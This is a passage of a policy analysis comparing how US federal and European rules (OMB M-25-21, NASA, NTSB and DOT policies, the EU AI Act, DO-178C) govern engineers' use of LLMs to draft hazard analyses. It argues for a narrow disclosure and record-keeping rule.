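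The strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI has this role, including the design, construction or testing of equipment that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed. An AI-drafted hazard analysis for a NASA rocket stage would fit this description well.

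NASA could still decide that the presumption doesn't hold. An official might argue that the engineers' judgment was the real basis for accepting the table and that the LLM had only provided a draft. Friedler raised this difficulty with the wording. The official would have to document the decision for NASA's chief AI officer, and NASA would have to publish a summary. Human review of the output isn't enough by itself to avoid the high-impact category, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

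Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

1. They test the AI before deployment, if necessary by sending it questions and examining the answers.
2. They complete an impact assessment that covers the AI's purpose, data, costs and possible effects. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the person accepting the risk signs it.
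3. They monitor the AI for poor performance and harmful effects.
4. They train and assess the people who operate it.
5. They provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
6. They give people affected by its decisions a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. They let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

These practices come close to the five elements of a governed decision. They include a stated purpose, a test, a named person who accepts the risk, and documentation. An agency must also have a plan to stop using high-impact AI that performs poorly, which could serve as a fallback if engineers have another way to do the work. But the practices apply to a use of AI, which can involve many decisions. NASA could approve "drafting hazard analyses with an LLM" once and then produce fifty tables under that approval, and someone would still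 need to accept each table.

A pilot project is exempt from the practices if it is small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, although the agency should still follow them where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Few of NASA's listed AI uses had gone beyond a pilot, so some may not have had to follow every practice yet.

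The rules for contractors are less clear. AI that a company uses to develop a rocket stage for NASA might count as AI used on NASA's behalf, but the memorandum's definition of an agency excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech runs for NASA, may fall under that exclusion. A contract that states which AI rules apply would settle this for a given project.

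### NASA, the NTSB and the Department of Transportation

NASA's AI Strategy Board and its September 2026 directive on data and AI establish who oversees AI at the agency. But project teams also need to know who may accept an AI-drafted hazard table and what evidence they need to do so.

In its compliance plan, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025), which investigates accidents, added its own criteria to the high-impact category, such as whether AI could influence an investigation's conclusions or the board's safety recommendations. Several senior officials and a governance board must review any AI system before deployment, and the agency immediately suspends any system that breaks the rules. It doesn't expect to grant waivers. When the plan came out in September 2025, the agency was still developing some of these measures, including the process for deciding which uses are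 high-impact.

These criteria suit an agency whose main job is to judge what went wrong. If an LLM leaves a maintenance record out of its summary of the evidence from a crash, the investigators may recommend the wrong fix for a whole fleet.

*U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (DOT, 2026) sets rules for the department's employees and contractors. The order is dated August 26, 2026, but gives its effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", apparently an unfilled placeholder. The FAA has a separate process for approving its own AI uses because it has independent legal powers.

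When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This improves on the department's earlier plan to draft regulations with Gemini, but the policy doesn't define validation, so an employee could still just proofread the draft.

Its rule on records is more worrying. The department automatically destroys prompts and outputs from generative AI after seven days. Staff have to move anything that counts as an official record into an approved system. If nobody recognizes within a week that a prompt is worth keeping, it will be gone before the public comments on the rule it helped produce. Engineers who kept hazard analysis prompts for only a week would have the same problem, since a design review may be months away.

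The policy explicitly excludes AI that regulated companies use or develop. An FAA engineer who uses an LLM to review a manufacturer's hazard analysis must therefore follow the policy, but the manufacturer's engineer who used the same LLM to write the analysis does not have to.

### Whom the rules bind

| Rule or plan | Whom it binds | Status | AI it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | The European Commission, when it writes aviation rules | Applies since July 27, 2026 | In the product |
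| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Organizations that supply or use AI | In force, weakened in July 2026 | All three kinds of use, but only staff literacy |
| NPA 2025-07 | Nobody yet | Proposed; responses to comments pending in September 2026 | Mainly in the product |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | Nobody directly | Proposed; comments closed in August 2026 | Mainly in the product |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Nobody yet | Draft in October 2026, due December 31 | In the product |
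| DO-178C and DO-330 | Companies that use them to show compliance | In use | In engineering work, for software tools |
| FAA roadmap | Nobody directly | Published in 2024 | Mainly in the product |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies, including NASA, the FAA and the NTSB | In force | In a public body's decisions, including its own engineering work |
| NASA's 2026 directive | NASA | Announced in September 2026 | In NASA's own work |
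| NTSB compliance plan | The NTSB | Issued in September 2025 | In a public body's decisions |
| Department of Transportation policy | The department's staff and contractors | Issued in August 2026 | In a public body's decisions |

### The same hazard table under different rules

Suppose four organizations use the same LLM to draft a hazard table and all of them miss ice in a vent line. The rules that apply depend on who they are:

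- NASA, designing its own rocket stage, must presume that the use is high-impact if the table is a principal basis for a safety decision. It then has to follow the seven practices or explain in writing why the category doesn't apply.
- A private US company designing a stage for its own rocket has no duty under M-25-21 or the department's policy. To launch commercially, it needs a license from the FAA, which considers the danger to the public.
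- A US aircraft manufacturer has to convince the FAA that its aircraft meets the safety regulations. If it chooses DO-178C and DO-330, it must verify or qualify tools used on the software, but a system-level hazard analysis is outside those documents.
- A European aircraft manufacturer has similar duties to EASA and must also support its engineers' AI literacy.

The rules have a similar gap for AI-drafted requirements, because DO-178C leaves validating them to the system-level process. None of the AI-specific rules above clearly requires the manufacturer to record that an LLM chose a number such as the rudder's airspeed limit.

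The private companies' tables may get just as much scrutiny as NASA's. A careful manufacturer might save every prompt and have its safety engineers work independently of the AI. Both steps would be voluntary, though, and a regulator would have no AI-specific rule to cite if the company did neither.

### Are new rules needed?

People who think existing duties are enough can point out that a manufacturer has to show its product is safe however its engineers did the work. Engineers also made serious mistakes with pencils, spreadsheets and conventional software, and regulators never needed to approve each tool separately. The FAA's principle of adding new methods only where the old ones are clearly insufficient supports this view.

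The argument is particularly good for code and simple parts. Engineers can check LLM-written code or an AI-designed bracket with existing methods, whereas a neural network inside an aircraft needs new ones.

New rules also take a long time. EASA published its first AI roadmap in 2020 and had issued no final rule from this work by September 2026. The EU postponed its high-risk requirements partly because technical standards were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected. A detailed rule about LLMs written today might describe tools that nobody uses by the time it takes effect.

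Requiring proof that a product is safe works only if someone knows which hazards to check. If a hazard analysis leaves out ice in a rocket stage's vent line, the stage can pass every planned test and still be unsafe. The regulator may miss the same hazard because it gets most of its information from the manufacturer, a problem that also weakened the FAA's review of MCAS.

The lack of known accidents is also weak evidence that the current rules are enough. Investigators would need the prompt and output to trace a missing hazard to an LLM, and no AI-specific rule in the table clearly requires a manufacturer to save them.

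There is therefore a good case for a narrow rule on AI in engineering, but only a weak one for a general rule. The narrow rule would cover work where later tests are unlikely to reveal omissions, mainly hazard analyses and system-level requirements. A manufacturer would have to disclose that it used AI, save the input and output, name the person who accepted the result, and describe how its engineers checked for omissions. The rule would go out of date more slowly if it specified these duties rather than a type of model.

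Such a rule would have drawbacks. Companies might fill in the description with standard phrases, and regulators would need staff who could recognize when they had. Some engineers might also stop reporting minor uses of AI to avoid the paperwork. No one has tested whether disclosure would lead to fewer missed hazards, so a regulator could try it on a few certification projects first, much as the FAA did with Collins's altitude function. NASA can put the same requirements in its contracts without waiting for a regulator.
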